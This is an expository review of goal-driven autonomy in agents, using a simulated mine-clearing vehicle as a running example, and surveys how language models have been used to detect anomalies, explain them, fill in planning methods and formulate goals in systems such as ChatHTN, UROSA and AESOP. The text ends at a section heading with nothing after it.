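# Language models as goal formulators and anomaly explainers in goal-reasoning systems

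## The goal-reasoning cycle and the knowledge it needs

Goal reasoning is an agent's deliberation about which goals to hold, as distinct from how to achieve a goal it already has. An agent is a program that senses and acts in a real or simulated environment. The best-known model of goal reasoning, goal-driven autonomy, has four steps. The agent detects a discrepancy between what it predicted and what it observes, explains the discrepancy, formulates a goal in response, and manages that goal alongside its others. For most of the field's history, people hand-wrote the knowledge that these steps require. Some recent systems use a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, to generate the explanation, the goal or both. Few of these systems are described as goal-driven autonomy, even when they carry out the same steps.

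Goal reasoning grew out of dissatisfaction with classical planning. A symbolic planner is a program that takes an initial state, a goal and a formal model of the available actions (what must be true before each one, and what each one changes), and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the state to the goal. Aha (2018) points out in *Goal Reasoning* that in classical planning nothing monitors the plan during execution, and the agent cannot change the goal. This is harmless under classical planning's assumptions. *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems*, by Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues, lists eight such assumptions, including that the agent knows the complete state of the world, that each action has one certain outcome, and that only the agent's own actions change the world.

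Outside those assumptions, a fixed goal can fail in two ways. The plan may stop working, in which case the agent can search for another, or the goal itself may stop being the right one, which replanning cannot fix. Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox (2020) also point out in *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* that unexpected events can invalidate an agent's goals as well as its plans. For example, if a vehicle has orders to clear two minefields and there is an undetected mine in the shipping lane between them, replanning only changes how the vehicle clears the minefields and leaves that mine in place.

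An agent cannot always ask a person which goal to pursue. Aha's example is an unmanned underwater vehicle, which may be out of contact with its operators for weeks. In any rich environment, it is also impossible to specify in advance which goal the agent should pursue in every situation. Aha writes such a specification as a function F_g: S → G, from all the states the agent could meet to the goals it should hold in them. If someone could supply the whole function, goal reasoning would only require looking up the goal for the current state.

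*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced goal-driven autonomy and ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), an agent tested in a US Navy training simulator. The ideas behind goal-driven autonomy are older than the name. Soar, a general problem-solving architecture, was already creating subgoals at impasses in 1983, and Aha credits a 2007 design by Michael Cox, which combined planning, execution and goal generation, as the direct inspiration.

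### A mine where none should be

*Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni, Cox and colleagues, 2019) describes a scenario simple enough to follow through the whole cycle. It simulates a harbour that ships must cross. Clearing a whole harbour of mines takes too long, so navies clear a lane through it, called a Q-route. An underwater vehicle named Remus expects mines in two areas of the lane, GA1 and GA2. Its initial goals are to clear GA1, clear GA2 and go home. After clearing GA1, Remus heads for GA2 and detects a mine at location-e, a waypoint between the two areas.

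Discrepancy detection comes first. In Aha's account, the planner attaches an expectation to each action in the plan, predicting what the agent will observe after carrying it out. This step compares the expectation with the actual observation and outputs a discrepancy if they differ. Otherwise, the plan continues. For example, Remus expected open water at location-e but observed a mine.

The explanation step then takes the discrepancy, along with the states before and after the action, and produces a hypothesis about the cause. Remus searches a store of explanation patterns, which are templates of cause and effect, and finds one in which an enemy submarine enters the area and lays mines. Nobody has seen a submarine, but the agent infers one because the pattern fits.

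Goal formulation uses the discrepancy, the explanation and the current state to produce a goal that nobody gave the agent. When Kondrakunta and colleagues describe the method in general, the new goal is to apprehend the enemy ship. In their worked example, the agent records the root cause as a mine at location-e inside the lane, and the new goal is that there be no mine at location-e. Both goals are reasonable, but they differ because one explanation goes further back along the causal chain than the other. This suggests that the goal depends heavily on which explanation is chosen.

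Goal management receives the new goal and the set of pending goals. It can add, change or delete goals in the set, and it selects the next one to send to the planner. In the worked example, Remus adds the new goal and pursues it immediately, postponing GA2. A vehicle low on battery might instead leave the new goal pending and finish GA2 first, though this example is not from the paper.

Earlier in the same mission, Remus encountered another unexpected mine, at location-b, and did not respond to it. That mine lay outside the lane, where no ship would pass. It was also a discrepancy, but the pattern requires a mine inside the lane, so the agent found no explanation and formulated no goal. Kondrakunta and colleagues reserve the word "problem" for anomalies that need a response, and they ran an experiment to test whether the distinction helps.

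### The extended planning problem

The same group formalized the cycle as a problem, which is easiest to understand by comparison with classical planning. A classical planning problem is a triple P = (Σ, s_0, g), where Σ is the model of states and actions, s_0 is the initial state, and g is the goal, which is given as part of the problem. A solution is a plan, a sequence of actions that, applied in order from s_0, ends in a state where g is true.

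In the extended planning problem, the goal is part of the solution. The input is (s_c, s_e, Bk, H_c), and a solution has the form (G_c, g_n, χ_c, π_c). The agent solves the problem repeatedly as it acts, and the subscript c marks the current round.

| Symbol | Meaning | At location-e |
|---|---|---|
| s_c (input) | current state | Remus is at location-e and so is a mine |
| s_e (input) | state the agent expected at this point | Remus is at location-e, with no mine |
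| Bk (input) | background knowledge: the action model Σ and a set Δ of operations on goals | how to move, survey and clear; how to create a goal |
| H_c (input) | episodic history: past agendas, plans, explanations, states and actions | GA1 cleared; the mine at location-b left alone |
| G_c (output) | updated goal agenda, the set of pending goals | the old agenda plus "no mine at location-e" |
| g_n (output) | goal chosen from the agenda to address next | "no mine at location-e" |
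| χ_c (output) | causal explanation of the gap between s_c and s_e | the matched pattern, with a mine in the lane as root cause |
| π_c (output) | plan | steps that remove the mine |

The set Δ is the part with no counterpart in classical planning. Each operation in it has a name, an optional input goal, preconditions and a result. Goal formulation is an operation that has no input goal and creates a new one, while all other operations turn an existing goal into a different one. The plan in the solution only has to achieve at least one goal on the agenda, in at least one way the world might turn out to be.

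The formalism also defines when a discrepancy d counts as a problem. It must be true in s_c but not in s_e, it must restrict a goal already on the agenda, meaning that no plan can achieve that goal without eliminating d, and the explanation must trace it to a root cause that was not itself one of the agent's goals. The mine at location-e does not clearly meet the second condition. None of Remus's three goals refers to ships, and a mine between the two areas does not obviously stop the vehicle from clearing GA2 or going home. The mine is a problem because it endangers shipping, and that knowledge is encoded in the condition "inside the lane", which a person put into the pattern.

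Kondrakunta and colleagues leave one output, the new goal agenda, only loosely specified. They require it to respond "appropriately", but acknowledge that there is no recognised definition of a correct goal agenda outside particular target problems. A plan can be checked against its goal, but the formalism provides no comparable standard for checking the goal itself.

### What people have to write by hand

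*Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011) calls the four tasks "knowledge-intensive", and somebody has to supply the knowledge for each.

*Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) distinguishes several kinds of expectations that goal-reasoning agents use. Immediate expectations cover the effects of the last action and the preconditions of the next. State expectations cover the whole predicted state, which the agent computes from the previous state by removing whatever the action makes false and adding whatever it makes true. Informed expectations cover only the accumulated effects of the plan so far, so unexpected mud beside the route would violate a state expectation but not an informed one. Regression expectations are computed backwards from the goal and cover only what the remaining steps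 need. All of these depend on an action model, which in these systems a designer has to write.

At location-e, the choice of what to check determines whether the agent notices the mine. A designer would ordinarily write the effects of a move in terms of the vehicle's position. An agent that checked only those effects would find itself at the intended position and carry on despite the mine, unless the designer had also included a clear path in the preconditions. Comparing the whole predicted state with the whole observed state detects the mine, but also every irrelevant change in the harbour.

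Explanation requires more knowledge, which Kondrakunta and colleagues store as patterns "engineered manually to fit the domain". The mine pattern has five parts. Two must match the agent's observations that the vehicle is at a certain place and that it detects a mine there. The agent then assumes the other three, which are that an enemy exists, that its submarine was in the area and that it laid mines. The system also assumes that exactly one pattern will fit any real problem.

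Two hypothetical variations show how this can fail. Suppose the mine came loose from GA2 and drifted to location-e. The pattern still fits, so the agent attributes the mine to a submarine, and if its goal is to apprehend the enemy, it searches for a submarine that was never there. Now suppose the obstacle is a large fishing net, one of the hazards Aha lists for underwater vehicles. No pattern mentions nets, and the agent treats an anomaly without a matching pattern as harmless, so it leaves the net where ships may run into it. The agent cannot tell whether a pattern is missing because the anomaly is harmless or because no designer thought of it.

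Going from causes to goals requires separate rules. ARTUE uses expert-written "principles", each describing a situation, the goal to formulate in it and how important that goal is. One rule in Powell and colleagues' examples links the signs of a storm to the goal of getting a ship into shelter. They state that ARTUE cannot respond to novel situations, meaning those its hand-written knowledge does not cover. Kondrakunta and colleagues use a more general function, which takes the actors or objects named in the explanation and returns the goal of eliminating them. This avoids writing a rule for each case, but the function can only produce elimination goals. In the drifting-mine illustration, it would never produce the goal of warning the ships.

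The hand-written knowledge for goal management consists mostly of priorities. ARTUE ranks its goals by fixed intensity levels. In *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules*, Brameld, Castro and colleagues (2024) work with ActorSim, a goal-reasoning toolkit from the US Naval Research Laboratory. In their simulated earthquake, a short list of rules puts rescuing people, clearing roads and dousing fires ahead of scouting. Brameld and colleagues note that because the original ActorSim's goal rules were written in Java, programmers had to anticipate every strategy the system would need.

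Researchers recognised this bottleneck early and tried to ease it by letting agents learn from an expert. T-ARTUE, Powell and colleagues' trainable version of ARTUE, queries an expert about which goal to choose when it meets an unfamiliar state. It sustained about 90 per cent of the hand-programmed ARTUE's performance after five training runs in a submarine-hunting scenario and after fifteen in a scenario with an iceberg and a storm. It needed few queries, averaging 27 in the first scenario and 11 in the second, though the "expert" was an automatic oracle that already knew the answers. When the oracle never criticised its choices afterwards, the agent could fail catastrophically because wrong assumptions from early in training went uncorrected.

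Brameld and colleagues let a trainer pause the simulation and add an exception whenever the system picks the wrong goal. The first rule is to do nothing. If somebody is buried, the trainer adds the exception "unbury". The rules were built on a small test city and then on a map of Kobe, and the system used them unchanged in Montreal, where it created 1,380 goals in 270 time steps. This is good evidence that such rules transfer across maps, but weaker evidence that they handle surprises, since all three cities have the same kinds of problems, namely burning buildings, blocked roads and buried people. The system still does nothing when it meets any other kind of problem.

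*Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023) takes the more radical view that the whole goal-reasoning cycle is unnecessary. In its experiments, a simulated Navy ship has the single goal of keeping costs down while hidden submarines hunt the cargo ships around it. At each turn the planner generates 30 possible worlds, plans five steps ahead in each and takes the action with the lowest average cost. Over 200 random worlds, this did better than fixed patrols and simple reactive strategies, and lost only to an agent that could see every submarine. The ship began to patrol without being given that goal. McKenney and Ruml conclude that a capable planner is better than a separate goal-reasoning component, whose reactions are mostly hard-coded.

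The comparison with goal-driven autonomy is indirect, because the planner was not tested against ARTUE or any other goal-driven agent. The hand-written knowledge has also mostly moved rather than disappeared. People still had to set the costs, 1 for a move and 80 for a lost cargo ship, and write the model of how submarines behave. A fishing net has no cost here and appears in none of the imagined worlds.

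### Language models and two kinds of revision

A language model might fill this gap. Its training text covers moorings, currents, fishing gear and many other subjects that the designer of a mine-clearing vehicle would not think to encode. Given a description of the mine at location-e, it can generate the explanation that the mine drifted, and it can generate a possible explanation for a net even though no pattern exists for one. These explanations may be false, but they give the agent candidates where it previously had none.

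An agent that uses a language model does not necessarily reason about its goals. A language-model agent runs a language model in a loop. The model chooses an action or a call to a software tool, reads the result and chooses again. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reproduces the prompt of a typical agent. At every turn, the model receives an objective, a memory of lessons from past errors and the trajectory so far, and it returns a thought, the name of a tool and the inputs for that tool. The trajectory grows and the memory can change, but the objective is only an input. The agent can declare the objective unsolvable, but its output has no field for proposing another.

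The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes the loop more formally, with the same structure. The agent receives a goal g and works out the user's intention once, before the loop starts, as I = Understand(b_0, g), where b_0 is its initial belief about the world. On each turn, it derives a smaller intention from I and its current beliefs, I_t = Dyn-decompose(b_t, I), and plans for that. New observations change the beliefs b_t, and through them the smaller intentions and the plan, but do not change I.

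*Autonomous Question Formation for Large Language Model-Driven AI Systems* (2026) observes that most such frameworks assume the task is predefined or comes from outside. In August 2026, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still listed goal formulation among the gaps in agentic AI. Both papers describe how people design the loop. An agent's behaviour may still depart from its written objective, and when this happens gradually, researchers call it goal drift.

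The standard loop provides plan revision, which changes the steps but keeps the same goal. Goal revision changes what counts as success by adding, replacing, weakening or dropping a goal. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues make the same distinction between plan repair, which looks for another route to the same goals, and goal reasoning, in which the goals themselves may change. Remus revises its plan if it steers around the mine on its way to GA2. Adding the goal that location-e be free of mines is a goal revision, after which a mission that ends with GA1 and GA2 clear but the mine still in place counts as a partial failure.

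Cardona-Rivera and colleagues observe that the field has no agreed way to tell when a situation calls for a new goal and when a new plan will do. They add that ordinary planners constantly create subgoals, one for every precondition that is not yet true, and that hardly anybody means this by goal-driven autonomy. For example, if Remus removes the mine because it blocks the only path to GA2, the removal is a step in the old plan. If Remus removes the same mine with the same movements because ships will pass that way tomorrow, it is pursuing a new goal. Somebody who watched only the vehicle could not tell these cases apart without knowing why it acted.

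## Deciding which steps the language model performs

A designer who adds a language model to the goal-reasoning cycle has three options at each of the four steps. The model can perform the step, and the agent then acts on whatever the model produces. The model can propose candidates that an ordinary program accepts or rejects. Or hand-written rules and search can perform the step without the model. An agent can mix these options, for example by detecting discrepancies with a program, explaining them with a model and ranking its goals by fixed priorities. The table shows the options for Remus, the simulated mine-clearing vehicle, when it finds an unexpected mine at location-e.

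| Step | Model performs it | Model proposes, program checks | Model stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a discrepancy | reads the sensor log and reports anything odd | lists what should be true at location-e; a program compares the list with the sensors | a program compares predicted and observed states |
| Explain it | names a cause, and the agent believes it | names several causes; a program discards those that contradict the log | a program searches the stored patterns |
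| Formulate a goal | writes a goal, and the agent adopts it | writes a goal in formal notation; a program checks that a plan for it exists | a rule turns the cause into a goal |
| Manage goals | decides whether GA2 can wait | ranks the goals; a program enforces the battery limit | fixed priorities decide |

A language model is most useful for steps where hand-written knowledge is insufficient, which in the harbour are explanation and goal formulation. It helps less with detection, because a short program can compare two lists of facts exactly, and the model's wider knowledge helps mainly in choosing which facts to compare.

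Cost and delay count against using the model, especially for steps that run often. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) puts a chatbot query at several seconds, roughly ten million times as long as the few hundred nanoseconds needed to use a stored rule. An agent that queried a model after every action to check its expectations would face that delay far more often than one that queried it only to explain surprises. The delay is a particular problem because one reason for letting agents choose goals, according to the Goal Reasoning Workshop (2025), is that events may move faster than a person can respond. A vehicle that cannot reach its operators probably cannot reach a model in a data centre either, so the model would have to run on board.

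Models are also less repeatable than rules. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025), in *ChatHTN*, found that ChatGPT rarely gave the same output twice for the same input, even when they set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Their planner could therefore fail on a problem and then solve it on the next attempt. A rule always returns the same goal for the same surprise, so its mistakes are easy to reproduce.

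Plans are easier to guarantee than goals because a program can check a plan against its goal. A program can confirm that the goal "no mine at location-e" is well formed and achievable, but not that it is worth pursuing. Having the model propose and a program check therefore gives much stronger guarantees for planning than for the goal-reasoning steps.

### Retrieving a goal from past cases

Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution. In *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025) explicitly combine it with goal-driven autonomy in an algorithm for language-model agents. The design comes from a 2010 game-playing system and uses two case bases. Each entry (s, g, e, p) in the planning case base contains a state, a goal, the state expected after achieving the goal, and a plan. Each entry (m, g) in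 the mismatch-goal case base links a mismatch between expected and actual states to a suitable new goal.

Lines 1 and 2 of the algorithm declare its inputs (the environment, the agent, an initial goal, the two libraries and some similarity functions) and its outputs (actions and changes of goal). The remaining lines run as follows:

- Line 3 starts the agent on its initial goal.
- Line 4 opens a loop that lasts as long as the environment is active.
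- Line 5 records the current state s_i and the current goal g_i.
- Line 6 opens an inner loop that lasts as long as the agent is pursuing g_i.
- Line 7 waits for a time t.
- Line 8 looks up s_i and g_i in the planning case base and retrieves the expected state e_c.
- Line 9 observes the actual state s_E.
- Line 10 tests whether e_c and s_E differ.
- Line 11 computes the mismatch m if they do.
- Line 12 looks up m in the mismatch-goal case base and retrieves a new goal g_c.
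- Line 13 sets the agent to work on g_c.
- Lines 14 to 16 close the test and the two loops.

Lines 8 to 11 detect a mismatch and line 12 formulates a goal, but no step between them explains the mismatch, even though Hatalis and colleagues list explanation among the four components of goal-driven autonomy. The formula they give alongside the algorithm, g_new = f_formulate(s_c, m, Retrieve_MCB(m)), adds the current state s_c as an input but not an explanation. If a mine laid by a submarine and a mine that drifted from GA2 produce the same mismatch, the agent retrieves the same goal for both. Any causal reasoning happened earlier, when a person or program stored the case.

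Goal management is missing too. Line 13 starts the new goal at once, and no line stores the old one, so Remus would lose GA2 unless the execution routine stored it. The problem with line 8 is that the library stores the state expected after the goal is achieved, but the inner loop makes its comparison while the agent is still working. Halfway to achieving GA2, the area is not yet clear, so the algorithm would report a mismatch even if the mission was going as planned. The algorithm works as intended only if the wait is long enough for the agent to finish, or if the library also stores intermediate states.

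No line of the algorithm calls a language model. Elsewhere in the paper, Hatalis and colleagues use the model for two tasks. The first is turning descriptions into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when the meanings are similar, so that the agent can find relevant cases. The second is adapting old solutions to new problems, written ŝ = f_LLM(q, C_q, Θ), where q is the new problem, C_q the retrieved cases and Θ the model's parameters. Both tasks would presumably take place within the lookups at lines 8 and 12, but the paper does not specify whether the model or something else performs f_formulate. The algorithm also has no branch for a failed lookup, which would occur if the agent encountered a fishing net and the library held only cases about mines.

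The agent can add a mismatch and its new goal to the library when the goal's "quality" exceeds a threshold. The paper doesn't define how to measure that quality, so the agent may store a bad goal and retrieve it again. Hatalis and colleagues proposed the algorithm but ran no experiment on it. They cite the 2010 system, which beat both rule-based goal-driven agents and agents that only replanned, but that system had no language model.

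### Calling the model when the planner runs out of methods

ChatHTN is a more concrete example of dividing work between a language model and a program, though it concerns planning rather than goals. It is a hierarchical task network planner, which breaks compound tasks into smaller ones until only primitive tasks remain, each corresponding to a single executable action. A method is a hand-written recipe for breaking down one compound task under stated conditions. An ordinary planner of this type fails when no method applies to a compound task. ChatHTN queries ChatGPT only in that case.

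In its worked example, the task is to move a package, pck, from src to dest, which are in different cities. A stored method divides this into a truck journey to airport ap1, a flight to airport ap2 and a truck journey to dest. Stored methods also break down the first truck journey into loading, driving and unloading. The planner then reaches the flight, planeTransport(pck, ap1, ap2), and finds no method for it.

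ChatHTN now sends two prompts. One gives ChatGPT the task, its preconditions and effects, the current state and the available actions, and requests a breakdown. The other sends the answer back and requests the same breakdown using only the exact names of the available actions. A good answer would load the package onto a plane at ap1, fly the plane to ap2 and unload the package. ChatHTN puts these actions at the front of its task list and inserts a verifier task after them. If t_0 is the task with no method and t_1, …, t_n are the tasks still waiting, the list becomes

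(ChatGPT's actions) · (t_0^ver) · (t_1, …, t_n)

where the dots join lists together. The verifier task t_0^ver changes nothing in the world, but its preconditions are the intended effects of t_0. For the flight, the main one is that pck is at ap2.

Suppose ChatGPT's plan left out the step of unloading the package. Every action in the plan could still run, but the package would be on the plane instead of at ap2, so the verifier task would fail and the planner would reject the answer. If the plan instead loaded the package onto a plane parked in another city, the loading action's preconditions would fail before the planner reached the verifier.

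The soundness argument follows from these checks. ChatHTN adds an action to the plan only if its preconditions hold in the predicted state, and it moves past a compound task only if that task's effects hold once all its subtasks are done. Because this applies at every level of the hierarchy, any plan it returns achieves each task in turn, however bad ChatGPT's other answers were. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues had to add verifiers after their own hand-written methods as well as after ChatGPT's answers, because they found to their surprise that methods that always worked by themselves could produce wrong plans when combined with ChatGPT's decompositions.

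The tests of ChatHTN used one problem each from parcel logistics, housework, and search and rescue. With all its methods, the planner solved the problems without calling the model. When the problems were made unsolvable, ChatGPT kept producing action sequences and the verifiers rejected them. In further tests, some of the methods were hidden and ChatHTN had five attempts per test. It found a plan in every listed case, but with methods for the top-level logistics task hidden, it needed four attempts in one test and all five in another. The model was GPT-4-turbo, which much stronger models have since replaced. A better model should need fewer attempts, but the soundness argument does not depend on the model.

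Xu and Muñoz-Avila extended ChatHTN to reuse verified answers. When an answer passes the verifier, the planner works backwards through the actions to find the conditions they need, replaces specific names with variables, and stores the result as a new method. It can then use a sequence written for rescuing Maria to rescue John without another query. On ten random problems in each of two domains, the planner made fewer queries with learning than without it and solved at least as many problems. It sometimes solved more, because fewer queries meant fewer chances of error. If each answer had a 90 per cent chance of being right, five independent queries would all succeed only 59 per cent of the time.

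The gains were smaller without the top-level method, when ChatGPT had to write the whole plan. Success rates were low in this case, and plans in logistics took about 50 to 80 actions. The learned methods are also narrow. A method learned from an answer that rescues two survivors works only for exactly two, so a third survivor requires a new query.

Soundness leaves three things open:

- **The goal may be wrong.** If somebody enters the wrong destination, ChatHTN will return a correct plan for delivering the package there.
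- **The domain model may be wrong.** The verifiers check the state that the planner predicts, not the world. If the action model omits bad weather, the plan passes every check while the plane stays on the ground.
- **The planner may find no plan.** Muñoz-Avila and colleagues state that ChatHTN is incomplete, so it can fail on solvable problems. ChatGPT's tasks sometimes sent it into infinite loops, which it now avoids by giving up when it meets the same state and task again.

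ChatHTN fills in missing methods but does not formulate goals. Given the task of clearing location-e, it could find a way to do so without a stored method, but it would never decide that location-e needed clearing. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025) comes closer to goal formulation by having a language model write the goal state in PDDL, a standard formal language for planning problems. A symbolic planner then searches for a plan, and a language model takes over the planning only if the symbolic planner fails or an action goes wrong unexpectedly. Although the model is only translating a task it received, the planner's checks would not catch a mistranslation.

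### Spreading the reasoning over several models

By contrast, UROSA (Underwater Robot Self-Organizing Autonomy) divides an underwater robot's high-level reasoning among several language-model agents (Buchholz, Carlucho and colleagues, 2025, *Distributed AI Agents for Cognitive Underwater Robot Autonomy*). A commander agent breaks the mission into subtasks, and specialist agents interpret camera images, plan movements, diagnose faults and write new software. Conventional controllers keep the vehicle stable. Before any agent's output reaches the rest of the robot, a program called a safety parser checks its syntax and enforces limits such as maximum speed and depth.

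UROSA's diagnostic agent performs the first two steps of the goal-driven autonomy cycle, although Buchholz and colleagues do not describe the system in those terms. The agent reads ten consecutive status messages, works out how each thruster should have responded to the commanded movement, compares that with the recorded signals and reports the likely fault. People still wrote the knowledge for this by hand, in an English prompt that contains the table linking movements to thrusters, the procedure to follow and the rules for classifying a thruster as dead or out of range.

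| Task | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steer two tethered vehicles round an obstacle, in simulation | 25 | 60–80% success per mission; 2.6–6.4 m more position error than a conventional planner |
| Plan a path from a picture of a map | 25 | 40–80% success per map; 3.0–8.1 m more position error |
| Interpret typed commands for a robot arm, in a tank | 10 | 9 understood; 1.3 s to plan, against 0.05 s for a conventional planner |
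| Return to a pipeline after a push, in simulation | 18 with memory, 18 without | 2.6–4.4 s with a memory of recent images, 5.9–12.6 s without |
| Diagnose disabled thrusters | 25 | all correct |
| Write and install a new software component | 30 | 70–80% success per type |
| Avoid another vehicle by negotiating | 40 | no collisions; smallest gap 0.21 m |

The navigation comparison put UROSA at a disadvantage, because the conventional planner received the obstacle's true position while UROSA had to find it by camera. The diagnostic test was easier than it appears, because every fault was a thruster that the experimenters had switched off. They also did not run an ordinary fault detector on the same data for comparison. Even if the 25 trials were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a true error rate as high as about 11 per cent.

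For goal reasoning, the way the commander agent handled obstacles matters more than the success rates. In some of the arm trials, the command did not mention obstacles, and the agent disregarded what the cameras showed and ordered a direct path, which produced a planned collision. Buchholz and colleagues intended this as a test of literal obedience, and the agent passed. A goal-reasoning agent should treat an obstacle in its path as a reason to reconsider, so the same behaviour would count as a failure of the goal-reasoning cycle.

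In the design, the commander agent also notices when the robot lacks a capability and requests a program to supply it, which is close to formulating a goal. In the trials, however, a person published the request. One simulated emergency was the loss of the inertial navigation system, and the generated program cut navigational drift by an estimated 70 per cent. This is good evidence that the model could write the program once it had the request, but the trials did not test whether the commander would have realised that the robot needed one.

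UROSA lets one model change another's instructions. A teacher agent reads a student agent's reports and rewrites the prompt that defines the student's job. Over 20 trials, the student went from describing the whole scene in about 45 words to naming only the target in about five. The student's standard of success changed, but people had set the teacher's objective.

The safety parser is a much weaker check than ChatHTN's verifier tasks. It can block a dive below the permitted depth, but it cannot detect a false diagnosis or an order to sail to the wrong place at a permitted speed.

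### Writing the knowledge before the mission

A language model can also run before the agent starts. Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024), in *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, used one to write problem specifications for Soar, a problem-solving architecture. Each specification, called a problem space, defines the possible states, the operators that move between them, the goal states and the constraints on the path. Soar can then search for solutions to many problems of the same class without using the model again.

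Wray and colleagues' system sends the language model a fixed series of prompts. The model characterises the problem, reviews and corrects its own description, defines the operators, suggests rules to guide the search and proposes test cases. They tried the system on water-jug puzzles, which require measuring out an exact amount with unmarked containers. To make recall from training data less useful, they also mixed quarts with gallons, added a third jug, and replaced the water with an invented form of energy on an alien spaceship.

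GPT-4's specifications for these three variations were good enough for Soar to use. A single prompt gave worse results, and its output for the mixed-units puzzle left out the different units. Much of the improvement came from the review step, which removed a goal state with four gallons in a two-gallon jug from the model's first attempt at the three-jug puzzle. The search rules also helped, cutting one search from over two million decisions to about 15,000. The model calls cost about three dollars in total. However, Wray and colleagues tested only one family of puzzles, generally ran each condition once, and translated the specifications into Soar's language by hand.

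The three-jug puzzle also shows how an offline author can alter a goal. The older, human-written specification requires one target jug to hold the required amount. GPT-4's revised version requires only that the jugs together hold four gallons. Filling the two-gallon jug, emptying it into the five-gallon jug and filling it again meets the new condition, but the old one requires another pour. The puzzle's wording allows either reading, but a planner using GPT-4's specification would correctly solve a slightly different problem, and no check on its plans would reveal the change.

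In the offline approach, a model would draft explanation patterns for Remus, covering nets, drifting mines and whatever else it could suggest, and people would review them before launch. At sea, the vehicle would run only fast, repeatable rules, but it would again have no explanation for anything that neither the model nor the reviewers had thought of. The learned methods of Xu and Muñoz-Avila fall between the two approaches, since the planner queries the model during the run but turns each verified answer into a permanent rule.

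A designer must also choose what controls when the model runs. In ChatHTN, a program controls this by testing whether any method applies. In UROSA, the commander agent, which is also a model, directs the other agents. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, argue that labels such as "planner" and "memory" hide differences like this one, and they compare systems by what triggers each operation and what it changes.

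In MIDCA, one of the older architectures Fan and Lan examine, a second reasoning cycle inspects the record of the first, diagnoses failures and switches the reasoning method during a run. An agent built this way could rely on its stored patterns and use a language model only after one of them failed. Fan and Lan also reviewed 42 recent systems, including some that join language models to belief-desire-intention architectures, which keep explicit commitments. None of the 42 is called goal-driven autonomy, though the searches did not target that term. None combined a lasting commitment to a goal with conditions for reconsidering it and the authority to change reasoning methods during a run.

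## Asking a language model to explain a surprise

An agent that asks a language model to explain a surprise needs a trigger for the request, a prompt that describes what happened, and an answer in a form it can use. Researchers have built such systems mostly for robots and for agents that play Minecraft, an open-ended game of gathering materials and making tools. They have not called these systems goal-driven autonomy.

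### What raises the alarm

The simplest trigger is a failed action. *Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner for Open-World Task Planning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes LASP, a planner for a simulated kitchen robot that calls GPT-4 when an action fails. An oracle, a program with the complete rules of the kitchen, decides whether each action succeeds. *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) presents DEPS, a Minecraft agent. A program checks the game's record of the agent's inventory for the item that a step should produce, and asks for an explanation if the item is not there.

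Neither trigger would have detected the mine in open water at location-e, a change that the agent did not cause. Both fire only when the agent's own action fails, and Remus's move to that point succeeded.

A planner can also detect a problem before the agent acts. In a kitchen example from *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025), a classical planner finds that a task has no solution. The language model then identifies the condition that no available action can achieve (the microwave being on) and proposes the missing action, turning it on.

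In other systems, the model itself detects the problem. In *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023), after a failed run, GPT-4 answers yes or no to whether the observations satisfy each of the robot's subgoals. In *FailSafe* (2025), a model checks a robot arm during the run. Every ten steps, it takes control from the program that normally drives the arm, looks for a failure and outputs recovery actions if it finds one. A model can catch problems that no designer listed, but each check requires a model call, even when nothing is wrong.

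Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, reduce that cost by pairing a fast detector with a slow model. Their system, AESOP, stores embeddings of scenes from past operations that went normally. It embeds each new scene as e_t and compares it with every stored embedding e_i, for example with the score

s(e_t) = −max_i (e_i · e_t) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e_t‖)

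The fraction measures how similar two scenes are, so the score is high when nothing in the store resembles the new scene. The alarm threshold is the score that 95 per cent of the normal scenes stay under, so roughly one normal scene in twenty will also trigger the alarm.

After an alarm, a larger language model reads a description of the scene and chooses either to continue or to use one of several listed fallbacks, such as landing elsewhere. Until the model responds, the controller keeps the vehicle on a path from which it can still reach every fallback. In 500 simulated scenarios, a quadrotor drone always reached the fallback that the model chose. It did so in only 23 per cent of cases with a planner that ignored the model's delay, and in 15 per cent with one that started planning only after the alarm.

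The guarantee depends on the answer arriving within the time allowed, which was 1.5 seconds in the simulation. When Sinha and colleagues timed the components on a drone's computer, recognising objects and embedding the scene took about 0.05 seconds, but a query to GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning averaged nearly 19 seconds. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) moves the slow reasoning ahead of the alarm, using models to anticipate failures and identify fallback goals during normal operation, so that only fast planning remains for the emergency.

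A detector of this kind compares a scene with past experience and does not use the plan. Remus has met many mines, so another one might look normal unless the scene description included its location, for example "a mine in the transit lane". The drone's descriptions similarly specified whether an object was "on the red box" where the drone had to land. Normal scenes can also trigger false alarms if they are unfamiliar. In simulated driving, an image-based version flagged 5 per cent of normal scenes when its store included the same routes, but 57 per cent when the stored scenes came only from other routes.

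AESOP's slow model assesses whether an anomaly is dangerous but doesn't identify its cause. When the drone detected an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground, the detector raised an alarm and the model correctly chose to land anyway. Remus needed this kind of assessment for the harmless mine at location-b, outside the lane. For the dangerous mine at location-e, Remus also needed to determine how the mine got there, so that it could decide whether to look for an enemy or for more drifting mines.

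### What the model is shown

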